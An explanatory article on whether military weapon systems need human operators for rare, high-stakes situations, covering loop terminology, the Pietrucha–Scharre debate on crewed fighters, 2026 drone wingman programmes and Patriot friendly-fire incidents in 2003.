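# Do military systems need human operators for rare, high-stakes situations?

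## Where people sit in combat systems, and what counts as a rare, high-stakes situation

Armed forces have automated parts of combat for decades. Radars pick out incoming aircraft from background clutter, computers predict a missile's position seconds ahead, and guided bombs steer themselves to coordinates. People still make many of the decisions, but which ones depends on the weapon. Soldiers, lawyers and engineers disagree about which decisions a person must still make.

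One common argument for keeping people in control is that machines may handle ordinary cases well, perhaps better than people do, but the system needs a person for the rare cases in which a mistake would be grave. Opponents reply that rare cases should not decide how militaries build every system, or that people do no better in them. Judging between these positions requires distinguishing a few terms that the public debate tends to confuse.

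An engagement is one use of a weapon against one target, from selecting the target to striking it. The operator is the person who directs, approves or supervises the weapon system, whether aboard it or at a distance. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) uses "weapon system" to include the munition, the launching platform, the sensors, the targeting process and the communications links, some of which may be on different vehicles.

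### In, on and out of the loop

The "loop" is the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking. Paul Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) sorts weapons by what the person in that cycle can do. Scharre is an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and led the group that drafted the Pentagon's original 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons.

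A system with a human in the loop cannot attack a target until a person approves that attack. The American C-RAM, which shoots down rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds aimed at bases, works this way. Its radars find and track the incoming round, and its software marks off a no-fire sector around every friendly aircraft. The operator checks that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that the engagement zone holds no friendly aircraft, then presses a button. Scharre thinks the machine could in theory do the whole job safely and lawfully by itself. A system can therefore be highly automated and still have a human in the loop, because the term requires only that a person approve each attack, however little thought they give it.

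With a human on the loop, the system attacks without waiting for approval while a person watches and can stop it. In its automatic mode, the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on many warships, detects an incoming missile, tracks it and fires, and the crew can order it to hold. C-RAM uses a land version of the same gun in a different mode. By Scharre's count, at least 30 countries had defensive weapons with a supervised mode like the Phalanx's in 2016. They have this mode because people approving shots one at a time could not keep up with a large enough salvo of missiles.

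When humans are out of the loop, the system, once activated, selects and attacks targets and nobody can intervene. The standard example is Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition (a small aircraft that circles over an area and then dives into its target) that searches for enemy radar emissions. According to a Hoover Institution essay, it is "basically an autonomous system", although its sensors cannot target people directly.

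The three arrangements differ in how much harm a failing weapon can do before somebody corrects it. Scharre calls this damage potential and says it depends on how dangerous the task is and how long the failure goes uncorrected. If a person must approve each shot, a fault can spoil one engagement before the operator has to approve another. A supervisor on the loop needs time to notice the problem and work out a response, and several bad engagements may happen meanwhile. With the person out of the loop, the weapon may continue until it runs out of ammunition. A weapon can also change from one arrangement to another. If the link to a distant supervisor fails, the system either stops attacking or continues as a fully autonomous weapon, depending on how its designers set it up.

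### Being aboard is not the same as deciding

Having people aboard a military system doesn't determine whether a person decides on each attack. The drones that made headlines in the 2000s and 2010s had pilots on the ground, relatively little automation and, as Horowitz and Scharre stress, a person in control of any use of weapons at all times. People often treat such drones as robots because their cockpits are empty. A warship with its Phalanx on automatic may have hundreds of people aboard, but none of them approves the individual shot.

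The Council on Foreign Relations' *Refreshed Autonomous Weapons Policy Will Be Critical* defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and pursues its target independently. By that definition, being uncrewed does not make an aircraft autonomous, and a "fire-and-forget" bomb that a person has aimed is not autonomous either.

A pilot in the cockpit may still have no first-hand knowledge of the target. A fighter pilot who fires at an enemy beyond visual range decides to shoot, perhaps within seconds, but Horowitz and Scharre point out that this pilot relies entirely on data from sensors and processors, and that computers then guide the missile. A pilot at a ground station who received the same data would have the same basis for the decision, apart from delays in the link.

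Physical presence does have one advantage, which is that people near a weapon can stop it more reliably than a remote supervisor can. The supervised weapons that Scharre surveyed are on ships, bases and vehicles with people in them, so the controls run through wires that an enemy cannot jam from afar, and the crew can physically disable a gun that malfunctions. A remote supervisor can intervene only through software, and a hack that causes the weapon to attack the wrong targets might also lock the supervisor out. This is a reason to keep someone close enough to disable the weapon, but it does not by itself justify having a pilot in every aircraft.

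### Three jobs for the operator

Scharre separates three roles that an operator may fill, often at once. As an essential operator, the person performs a task the weapon needs to avoid missing or failing, such as steering it. As a moral agent, the person judges whether destroying this target, here and now, is worth the likely harm to bystanders. As a fail-safe, the person halts or changes the attack when the weapon malfunctions or circumstances change. The American airmen who steered a missile away from a church during the 1999 Kosovo air campaign filled all three roles.

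Automation can take over steering a weapon while people keep other roles. A GPS-guided bomb flies to its coordinates unaided, so the crew are no longer essential operators once they have released it. But if the bomb has a data link that lets them abort it, and they can see the target area just before impact, they can still judge whether the strike is right and call it off. Scharre finds the same division outside war. A life-support machine keeps a patient alive while people decide whether to continue, and an airliner's automation does most of the flying while the pilots stand by in case it fails.

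A person can fill the two remaining roles only with a working link, a view of the target and enough time, as in the example of the bomb. Scharre concedes that the pressures that lead militaries to automate the steering, above all the need for speed, may also leave too little time for judgment.

The moral agent and the fail-safe are easy to confuse because both roles end in a veto, an operator's decision to block an attack that the system has recommended or begun. The fail-safe checks whether the weapon is doing what its users intended, while the moral agent judges whether they should intend it, a question that arises even when every component works perfectly. In 2016, Scharre predicted that both roles would be far harder to automate than steering. C-RAM already complicates that forecast because it automatically blocks fire in a sector around friendly aircraft, and Scharre says it tracks those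 aircraft more precisely and reliably than people could. A machine can therefore do at least part of the fail-safe's work, but how much of the rest can be automated is still an open question.

### How rare, and how bad

A rare, high-stakes situation arises in few engagements, but a wrong decision in it does grave or irreversible harm. Rarity can be measured in two ways, and people who disagree about the argument are sometimes using different measures.

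A situation's rarity can be measured per engagement or over a whole campaign. If the situation has a probability *p* of arising in a single engagement, the expected number of cases in a campaign of *N* engagements is *N* × *p*. If engagements are independent of each other, the chance of at least one case is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Suppose that *p* is 1 in 10,000. A unit that fights 50 engagements has about a 0.5% chance of ever meeting the situation, which its soldiers can reasonably treat as negligible. An air force that fights 20,000 engagements should expect two cases on average, and has about an 86% chance of at least one.

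*N* should measure exposure, the number of occasions on which the failure in question could occur, which may differ from the number of engagements. A battery can mistake an airliner for an attacker only where airliners fly, so a site beside a busy air route has far more exposure than one in an empty desert, even if both fire equally often. Treating failures as independent is also a strong assumption, because weapons that run the same software share its faults. Scharre warns that many of them could fail at the same moment. Shared faults don't change the average number of errors, but they make errors occur in clusters separated by long quiet periods.

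Nobody knows *p* very well, either. Scharre cites the physicist Richard Feynman, who found after the Challenger disaster that people at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates and managers the lower ones. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, fewer than 100 missions later, which supports the engineers' estimates. If estimates for a weapon varied as widely, the expected number of disasters in 1,000 engagements would range from 10 to 0.01. Any argument that depends on the exact rate of a rare event is therefore just as uncertain.

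The harm also varies in size and reversibility. Firing an interceptor at a flock of birds wastes an expensive but replaceable missile, while shooting down an airliner kills everyone aboard. Scharre lists civilian deaths, the killing of friendly troops, and unintended escalation in a crisis among the possible results of a failed engagement. Escalation may spread the harm well beyond the original target. Mistakes also become harder to reverse as the engagement proceeds. An operator can easily relabel a radar track wrongly marked "hostile" before launch, and can divert some weapons after launch, but can't undo the damage after impact.

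Firing and holding fire can both be grave mistakes. If the track really is an incoming missile, a crew that holds fire may lose the ship. The rule "when in doubt, stop" is therefore safe in some rare situations but fatal in others.

### Cases that designers foresaw and cases that nobody did

An airliner crossing a war zone is uncommon, but designers of air-defence systems can foresee it. Engineers can feed the system civil flight routes and transponder signals, commanders can write rules for such encounters, and crews can rehearse them. In 1983, by contrast, Soviet warning satellites registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as missile launches, which Scharre classes as an unanticipated interaction with the environment.

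The second kind is closer to what engineers call an edge case, a situation at or beyond the limits of what a system was designed, trained or tested for. Edge cases overlap only partly with rare, high-stakes situations. The airliner is a rare case with terrible stakes, but it may be well within the design limits. Many edge cases are harmless, and some are common. If a target-recognition program trained on desert footage were used on a snowy front, edge cases would occur every day.

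People have different roles in foreseen and unforeseen failures. In Scharre's analysis, operators have effective control over an autonomous system when they can predict how it will behave, including when it will fail, and can correct it when it does. If people know that a system confuses two kinds of aircraft, they can fix the software or keep the system away from places where both fly. Neither remedy needs anyone watching at the moment of attack. A failure that nobody predicted can only be corrected when it happens, which requires a person or some other safeguard able to notice it. The case for a human fail-safe is therefore strongest for unforeseen failures, for which estimates of *p* are also least trustworthy.

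In practice, it can be hard to say whether a situation was foreseen. Everyone expects airliners, but fewer people expect one that is off its route with a faulty transponder during a real attack. Someone may also have foreseen a case without telling the person on duty. Scharre argues that as weapons grow more complex, operators find it harder to know the limits of the weapons' behaviour, and testers cannot try every combination of circumstances.

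### Why "autonomous weapon" still has no settled meaning

Most definitions describe an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) calls this the predominant view and finds versions of it in documents from the Pentagon, the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch. The definition covers weapons with a human on the loop as well as those with a human out of it, including some platforms that are decades old. Britain once used a much narrower definition. According to Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot*, its defence ministry in 2011 reserved the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher level intent and direction", which comes close to requiring a general artificial intelligence. An automatic ship's gun meets the first definition but falls far short of the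 British one.

On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts adopted a common description of lethal autonomous weapons. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, and 128 countries backed the text, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The text describes a combination of weapons and technological components that, operating together, can identify, select and engage a target with lethal results "without intervention by a human being operating the system". In August, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) had called the draft description "workable and principled" and urged states not to narrow it.

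The legal scholar Aurel Sari, writing in EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), argues that "operating together" is looser than the "functionally integrated" combination required by an earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). The earlier wording tied the definition to parts that the weapon needs in order to work. Under the newer wording, in a network where any of several sensors might supply the target, the components that make up "the weapon" can change from one engagement to the next. The group's chair maintained that the two phrases mean the same thing. Sari is also concerned that the capability test, read literally, might cover a sensor merely because it could supply data for an autonomous attack, and that the test fits awkwardly with the loop terms, which describe how people are using a weapon at a given time. The Lieber Institute's *Why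 Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* similarly objects that many existing weapons fall under more than one of the Pentagon's categories, depending on their mode.

It can be unclear whether a person has selected a target. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, imagines a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of enemy tanks, spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. If the drones then search for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether they are still attacking targets a person selected or selecting their own, and US policy does not specify how tightly a person must define the group. Other programs only recommend targets to people. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI judged that an earlier UN draft would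 not cover these programs, although some participants in the debate think they raise much the same concerns.

In November 2026 the treaty's members agreed to spend two years on an international instrument. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reported that some governments objected to the word "negotiate", so the members settled on "elaborate". The conference's president, Julien Thoni, said the work should establish which weapons international humanitarian law can forbid and which it can only regulate.

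## The argument for keeping a person, and the 2015 dispute over fighter pilots

In 2015 Ray Mabus, then US Secretary of the Navy, predicted that the F-35 stealth jet "almost certainly will be" the last manned strike fighter his department would buy. Mike Pietrucha, an Air Force colonel with 156 combat missions as an electronic warfare officer in two-seat fighters, thought this was a fantasy. In *Why the Next Fighter Will Be Manned, and the One After That* (2015), he argued that a machine would have to master three jobs before it could replace aircrew: flying the aircraft, reworking the plan as the fight changed, and firing the right weapon at the right target for the right reasons. He considered flying the easiest and illustrated each of the other two with a mission.

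### Phuc Yen and the Serbian church

On 8 February 1968, two American F-4D Phantoms flew to Phuc Yen, a heavily defended airfield in North Vietnam, to attack bombers that had tried to hit US positions around Khe Sanh two days earlier. About a minute from the airfield, enemy fire tore off part of the lead jet's left wing, stopped one engine and wounded John Corder, one of the two captains aboard. The jet slowed from 600 knots to 180, too slow for its cluster bombs to be effective. The other Phantom strayed into low cloud and had to abandon its attack.

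Corder and his crewmate, Tracey Dorsett, flew on. They used the jettison button, which crews normally press to shed loads in an emergency, to drop the bombs and fuel tanks from the left wing onto one of the bombers. Then they circled back under fire and dropped everything else on a second bomber from 40 feet. They disabled both bombers, flew their damaged plane to Laos, ejected and survived. Pietrucha thinks a machine would more likely have aborted, because he believes no conceivable amount of programming would let it carry out the mission that way.

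The raid is good evidence that people can improvise, but it only loosely fits the argument about rare, high-stakes situations. A machine that turned back would have missed an opportunity, and the surviving bombers might have attacked again, but it would not have struck anyone by mistake. The decision was also hard in large part because of the danger to the two men aboard. Phillips-Levine, Phillips-Levine and Mills, two Navy aviators and a Marine officer, point out in *The Future is Unmanned* (2021) that commanders can take greater risks with uncrewed aircraft. Corder had put the chance of losing at least one Phantom at 100 percent. A commander with uncrewed aircraft could have accepted those odds and sent several more.

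The second mission fits much better. On 17 April 1999, during the Kosovo air campaign, two F-15E fighters went after a mobile early-warning radar in Serbia. One crew launched an AGM-130, a guided weapon with a 2,000-pound warhead, at coordinates supplied by the headquarters that ran the air campaign. The weapons officer in the jet steered it using an infrared picture from a sensor in the weapon's nose. Twelve seconds before impact the picture sharpened, and the crew saw a tower where they had expected a radar. They looked around it, realised that it belonged to a church and, with three seconds left, steered the weapon into an empty field several hundred metres away. Other aircrew who reviewed the tape could make out a Serbian Orthodox church but could not positively identify a radar.

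The weapon had not malfunctioned. It was flying where people had sent it, which was apparently the wrong place. In those nine seconds the crew acted as a fail-safe, by noticing that the target was missing, and as moral agents, by considering what it would mean to hit a church. A fairly simple machine might have managed the first task. A weapon that aborts whenever it fails to recognise its target would spare a church standing where the radar should be, provided the recognition works. That rule would not help if the radar were parked beside the church. Pietrucha believes the crew would probably have ditched the weapon in that case too, because the consequences of hitting the church outweighed the value of the radar.

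### The argument in five premises

Pietrucha tells stories and does not set out a formal argument, but the reasoning behind the church example can be put as follows:

1. Situations will arise in which carrying out the planned attack would do grave harm.
2. Machines will mishandle some of them.
3. A person would judge them better.
4. A person placed in the system will notice the problem and act in time.
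5. The harm avoided this way outweighs the everyday cost of human control.

So, as a general rule, a person should stay in control.

The conclusion needs all five premises. For example, if people would judge better but notice too late, their judgment won't prevent the harm. The church incident shows that premises 1, 3 and 4 can be true together, since the situation arose, the crew judged well and they acted with three seconds to spare. It can't show how often they are. Aircrew replayed the tape and retold the story because the crew caught the mistake, and a crew that failed to recognise a church would have had no such story to tell. Pietrucha mostly asserts premise 2, saying that such judgment is "not a reasonable expectation for a machine", and gives no figures for premise 5.

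Pietrucha also argues that the person should be in the aircraft, which depends on showing that somebody outside it could not do the job. He says that remotely piloted drones can respond up to three seconds late, that an enemy can attack their communications links, and that a distant pilot cannot feel what the aircraft is doing. He cites a Predator drone lost in Afghanistan in October 2012. Its pilot, on the other side of the world, responded to a propeller warning, briefly commanded reverse thrust, and found that the propeller had frozen in that position. The pilot eventually crashed the drone on purpose in empty terrain. Investigators also blamed a faulty checklist and incorrect simulator training, which weakens the accident as evidence for a pilot in the cockpit, because they might have misled a pilot aboard as well.

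### Scharre's reply

Scharre disputed this extra premise in War on the Rocks' *Yes, Unmanned Combat Aircraft are the Future*, but he accepted much of the rest. He agreed that war should remain a human enterprise, that machines were unlikely to match people soon at decisions that depend heavily on context, such as choosing targets, and that taking the pilot out of an aircraft removes its best brain. He called satellite-controlled drones "in many ways the worst of all possible options" because of their delays and because they give pilots a poor sense of the aircraft's surroundings. He thus accepted premises 2 and 3, at least for the near future. The dispute was mainly about where the person should sit and how much the machine must do alone.

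Scharre answered the first question by arguing that the person making the judgment need not be in the cockpit. The aircraft could find and track possible targets and send a few still pictures to a person, who would make the final decision. To show how little data this takes, he reproduced the Serbian church as a 15-kilobyte image, with the building clearly recognisable. He also printed a 12-kilobyte frame from an F-15 strike in Iraq, which was grainy but good enough for a trained operator to tell a tank from a bus. He wrote that a 1990s 56K modem could carry two such frames a second with capacity to spare.

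That last figure is wrong, although the mistake does not defeat the argument. A 56K modem carries 56 kilobits, or 7 kilobytes, a second, so a 12-kilobyte frame takes about 1.7 seconds to send and the 15-kilobyte picture of the church about 2.1 seconds. In the nine seconds the crew took to recognise the church and decide what to do, a controller with that modem would have received about four pictures. Sending two 12-kilobyte frames a second would require 192 kilobits a second, more than three times the modem's capacity but still far less than high-definition video needs. One sharp picture was enough to identify the church, but it is less clear that four would have been enough for someone to find an empty field and steer towards it.

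On the second question, Scharre replied that "full autonomy" is the wrong standard. Pietrucha had claimed that only a fully autonomous aircraft could replace a crewed fighter, and that nobody could build one in the foreseeable future. Scharre objected that human pilots are not fully autonomous either, since they work within their training, their rules of engagement and their commander's intent. He argued that an uncrewed aircraft needs only enough autonomy to do a useful task under realistic conditions, while people decide the rest. This is an early statement of what people now call human–machine teaming.

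He also wanted such aircraft for their endurance. Fighters flying from Guam to Taiwan would spend more than three and a half hours travelling each way, or about 90 percent of an eight-hour sortie in total. By Scharre's estimate, keeping 16 crewed fighters over Taiwan would take more than 500 aircraft, while fewer than 70 uncrewed ones with a refuelled endurance of 16 hours could do the same. This reduction comes from taking the pilot out of the aircraft, so it doesn't require removing human judgment from the attack.

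### When the link breaks

Scharre's position depends on a working link between the aircraft and the person. He accepted that an enemy would jam satellites and that stealthy aircraft could not broadcast freely, so he proposed short-range, line-of-sight links that are hard to detect or jam, like those F-22s and F-35s already used within their own fleets. The person could be in a nearby aircraft, or farther back with a chain of uncrewed aircraft relaying the signal.

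The church incident shows why the type of link matters. The crew took nine seconds to change the weapon's course, and did so three seconds before impact. If they had taken as long over a link with a three-second delay, their command would have arrived as the weapon hit the church. A line-of-sight link avoids most of that delay.

The church strike also shows that a crew in an aircraft can still depend on a data link. They saw the church through a sensor on a weapon flying far from their jet, so jamming between the weapon and the jet would have blinded them just as it would have blinded a controller on the ground. Having a crew in the cockpit helps most when they can see the target with their own eyes or with sensors aboard the aircraft. That is one reason the Stimson Center's *The Future of American Airpower* (2026), which argues that missiles and drones have made crewed bombers and deep-strike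 fighters unnecessary, would still keep pilots for close air support, the job of attacking enemies who are fighting friendly troops. If the radio fails, a pilot overhead can still follow tracer rounds or respond to flashes from a mirror. But the church strike was an attack on supplied coordinates far from friendly troops, the kind of mission that the Stimson Center would give to missiles. If a missile without a video link had been used, nobody could have noticed the church.

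An aircraft that loses its link before firing can hold fire and return to base. Phillips-Levine and colleagues rely on such "lost link" procedures, and add that hackers threaten a modern crewed fighter just as much, since it too is full of networked computers. That is a fair point about hacking, but a pilot whose radio is jammed can still see, decide and fly. A weapon already in flight can't return to base. If its link had failed 12 seconds from the church, it would have needed an instruction to fly somewhere harmless, and someone would have had to choose that place before launch.

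The US Air Force has had to choose between these possibilities for its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), uncrewed jets designed to fly as wingmen to crewed fighters. *Ready, Fire, Aim* (2025) describes how its leaders changed their minds. Browne, Harp and colleagues, who wrote the paper, are four Air Force officers with long experience of flying and testing stealth fighters and drones. In early 2023 senior leaders said that the drones must be able to operate "untethered", because an enemy would try to disrupt communications. By late 2024 they wanted to control the drones tightly through line-of-sight links, and Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said that drones that lost contact would return to base by default, "which takes them out of the fight".

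Flying home when contact is lost protects bystanders from an unsupervised drone, but it also takes the drone out of the fight. It would have spared the church if contact had failed before launch, but it would not have stopped the bombers at Phuc Yen. Browne and colleagues also warn that when one pilot directs several drones, that pilot's aircraft becomes an especially attractive target, because destroying or jamming it removes all the drones from the battle. Scharre was right that the person who judges a target can be outside the aircraft that attacks it. But this arrangement is reliably safe only if holding fire is acceptable whenever the link breaks, and a force defending itself against incoming missiles might not be able to hold fire.

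### Were the cases rare?

Pietrucha calls decisions like the one over the church "a routine demand we place upon fighter aircrew", so he would reject the usual description of them as rare. He had been among the aircrew who reviewed the tape, and about two weeks later he led a flight of four aircraft that found a church in its sights and also ditched its weapons. A second group of four in the same strike had been forewarned. It found a private car and "a busload of nuns" at its target and brought its weapons home.

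Three such mistakes in about two weeks hardly seem like a freak event, but Pietrucha does not say how many strikes hit the right target, so his account can't be used to calculate a rate. His own record of one such mission in 156 gives a very rough guess of 0.6 percent. At that rate, a unit that flew 50 missions would have a better than one-in-four chance of encountering at least one such case, compared with 0.5 percent if the rate were 1 in 10,000. The guess could be too low, because he may have left out other cases and many of his missions may not have involved dropping anything. It could also be too high, because officers who have nearly bombed a church are more likely than others to write an article like his.

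Rarity also depends on how narrowly one describes the situation. Hardly anyone will ever again attack a parked bomber with jettisoned fuel tanks. Yet Pietrucha says that crews routinely face changed timings, failed systems, bad weather and aircraft that drop out, and that targets change occasionally. Suppose there are 200 kinds of dangerous surprise and each occurs in 1 mission in 10,000. A crew would almost never meet any particular kind, but would meet at least one in about 1 mission in 50. If a designer dismissed each kind as negligible, the aircraft would be unprepared for all of those missions.

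If the cases are common, premise 1 is secure and premise 5 is easier to defend, since a human check would prevent harm more often. The objection that rare cases shouldn't set the rule also becomes much weaker. But it is easier to prepare machines for common cases too, because engineers can collect examples, test software against them and write procedures. Browne and colleagues summarise, then attack, a related argument from advocates of autonomy that once one aircraft's software has a new skill, engineers can copy it to every other aircraft. Pilots have to pass on their lessons one conversation at a time. Pietrucha, for example, learned about Phuc Yen from Corder over dinner.

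The example of the nuns is a good test of that reply. After the first incident, aircrew had foreseen and discussed that there may be a church where the target should be. The warned crews then encountered a bus and recognised it as another case of the same mistake, although it looked nothing like a church. An engineer who added Serbian churches to a list of forbidden targets would have prepared the software for the second church but not for the bus. A rule requiring the weapon to positively identify the radar would have covered both, again assuming that the recognition worked. How much human judgment these cases required therefore depends partly on whether designers can find a general rule behind them.

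### Crewed fighters and their wingmen in 2026

Pietrucha's prediction about the next fighter has held up better than Mabus's. On 29 September 2026 the US Navy gave Boeing a contract worth more than $20 billion to develop the F/A-XX, a new carrier-based strike fighter. In the official announcement, *Department of War and U.S. Navy Award Boeing Contract for F/A-XX* (2026), acting Navy Secretary Hung Cao says the jet will help "the world's best aviators" to "fight, win, and come home safe". Phillips-Levine and colleagues had warned in 2021 that a crewed Navy fighter would be obsolete when production began in the mid-2030s.

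The Air Force has also chosen a crewed aircraft, Boeing's F-47, as its next fighter and plans to buy at least 185, according to *F-47 program producing test aircraft, on schedule for 2028 flight* (Stassis, 2026). The F-47 belongs to a "family of systems" that includes the CCA drones, and the Navy wants the F/A-XX to work with such drones too.

These purchases show what the two services decided, but they are only indirect evidence that Pietrucha's premises are true. The Air Force paused its crewed fighter in July 2024, partly because of its price and ostensibly because autonomous technology was advancing, then revived it in March 2025. The Pentagon tried to freeze the F/A-XX before awarding the contract, as Trevithick (2026) reported in *Boeing Wins F/A-XX Next Generation Navy Stealth Fighter Contract*. Phillips-Levine and colleagues suspect that another influence was that many Navy leaders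 are pilots who find it hard to imagine a computer doing their job.

Scharre also arguably foresaw the present arrangement. In 2015 he expected human aviators to be "quarterbacking" uncrewed aircraft from nearby, and the Air Force used the same word for a test in early October 2026. According to D'Urso's *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (2026), an F-22 pilot gave high-level tactical orders to a YFQ-44A, one of the two competing CCA designs, and the drone's software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. In February, The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026) described how an F-22 pilot had directed an older drone, the MQ-20, through patrols and simulated engagements. Pietrucha had also allowed for something like this, writing that uncrewed "consort" aircraft were nearly feasible but would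 not adequately replace human wingmen.

Software has made the most impressive progress in flying and manoeuvring, the parts of the job that Pietrucha expected to be easiest to automate or that have the clearest rules. In the 2020 AlphaDogfight Trials, run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, a Heron Systems program beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator. The program had been trained in more than four billion simulations, and it often made head-on gun attacks, which pilots are not allowed to use in training because they are so dangerous. But Trimble notes in *Does Software Now Allow Fighters To Operate Autonomously?* that the program was always given its opponent's exact position. In a real fight, that position has to be estimated from imperfect sensors. Trimble suggests it would be harder still to intercept an aircraft that has entered restricted airspace and judge whether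 its pilot is hostile or lost.

DARPA then moved the experiment into a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16. After a flight in 2024, Kendall said that the software had "roughly an even fight" with an experienced pilot, and the Air Force announced that nobody aboard had touched the controls at any point. Browne and colleagues found that the announcement was wrong. The software had flown only certain parts of the test, could not take off or land by itself, and had fought with the opposing aircraft continuously sending it good data on that aircraft's position. The Air Force corrected its press release after they asked about this. Software has advanced a great deal since those tests, so they are poor evidence of what it could do now. They do show that software can win a dogfight without solving the church problem, because nobody in such a test has to work out what the target is.

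The uncrewed wingmen have since begun firing real missiles. A YFQ-44A launched an AIM-120 air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert in July 2026. The rival YFQ-42A fired one from an internal bay, as Stassis (2026) reported on 1 December in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*. Both aimed at digital targets in secluded airspace. That is a sensible way to check that a missile leaves the aircraft safely and receives its data, but the tests included no civilian objects such as an airliner, church or bus.

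For now, the Air Force says that people will decide whether to fire. "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons," it stated after the July shot (D'Urso, 2026, *YFQ-44A CCA Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM for the First Time*). In Aerospace America, the drone specialist Caitlin Lee, the F-16 pilot Jesse Breau and the computer scientist Keeley Erhardt also think that a person would have to approve the release of an air-to-air missile, but that some of the intelligence must be aboard the drone because even a brief break in a data link could ruin a mission. The person approving the shot may be a fighter pilot who is also trying to survive. Browne and colleagues argue that aerial combat already strains pilots' attention, and that supervising unreliable drones would add to the load. The October test paired one F-22 pilot with one drone and simulated the combat tasks, so it could not measure how carefully a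 pilot would check the targets of several drones in a real fight.

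## Whether machines fail in situations nobody foresaw

Pietrucha offered little evidence for premise 2, that machines will mishandle some of the situations in which a planned attack would do grave harm. Scharre supports it by pointing out that automated systems do only what their programmers specified, so they tend to work well in the conditions the programmers had in mind and may fail badly in others. Engineers call this brittleness. A brittle system may still outperform people in ordinary conditions, so a long record of success in those conditions is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

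### Rules that meet an unplanned input

Failures of hand-written software often begin in programming and testing. Programmers write rules for the inputs they expect, and testers, who have much the same expectations, confirm that the rules work for those inputs. When an unexpected input arrives in the field, the software still applies those rules because it has no others. When eight F-22 fighters crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific, all their onboard computers shut down, and Scharre says the failure nearly caused the loss of the aircraft. Testers had not discovered what crossing the date line would do to the software, even though everyone knew the line was there.

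Adding rules covers more situations, but it also adds code that can contain errors. Scharre cites estimates that rigorous testing can reduce errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per 1,000 lines of code. The F-35's software has more than 20 million lines, so at those rates it would contain between 2,000 and 10,000 errors, though most would probably never hurt anyone. NASA eliminated errors from the space shuttle's code, but that code had only about 500,000 lines, and the work took teams of engineers.

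Rules can also fail when people move them to a new setting. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, argues that this happened to Patriot, the American air-defence system he studied for decades as an Army psychologist. Patriot's operator is in the loop in its semi-automatic mode but only on the loop in its automatic mode. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to fight nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower down, among many friendly aircraft, where it is far easier to misidentify an object. Hawley's early studies supported the view that Patriot's rules were too brittle for automatic use against aircraft.

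### The Tornado and the Hornet

Patriot did its main job well during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The board counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. But Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

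The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait late on 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that as the pilot began to descend, the jet's flight path matched Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew's screen showed such a missile coming straight at them. Their equipment sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and received no reply. With about a minute to decide, the crew fired, as their rules for self-defence allowed, and killed both men in the Tornado.

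The British board of inquiry found eight contributory factors. Patriot's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world. The known threat from Iraq would have justified much tighter criteria. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF signal. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew had a poor picture of the aircraft around them. The board thought that if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

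Officials at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the war, put more weight on the transponder. They said its failure had caused the misidentification, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). A reply from the transponder would have prevented the engagement. But The Cove, an Australian Army website, points out that Patriot analysed the Tornado's speed, altitude, angle of descent and flight as one of a pair, and still classified it as a missile. The classification rules worked as written but were too broad for the place where the US Army used them.

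On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet over central Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Accounts differ. Hawley writes that after the Tornado's loss, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that people could take a second look before any shot. Patriot then displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker and found the nearby Hornet.

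The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes CENTCOM's summary, according to which people at two batteries and a command centre mistook the Hornet itself for a missile. Each report made people at the other sites more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch. The summary did not explain how they confused a jet with something much faster. Hawley's version doesn't need to explain this, because in it the track they were following was never the jet's. In both versions, people failed to catch an initial false identification.

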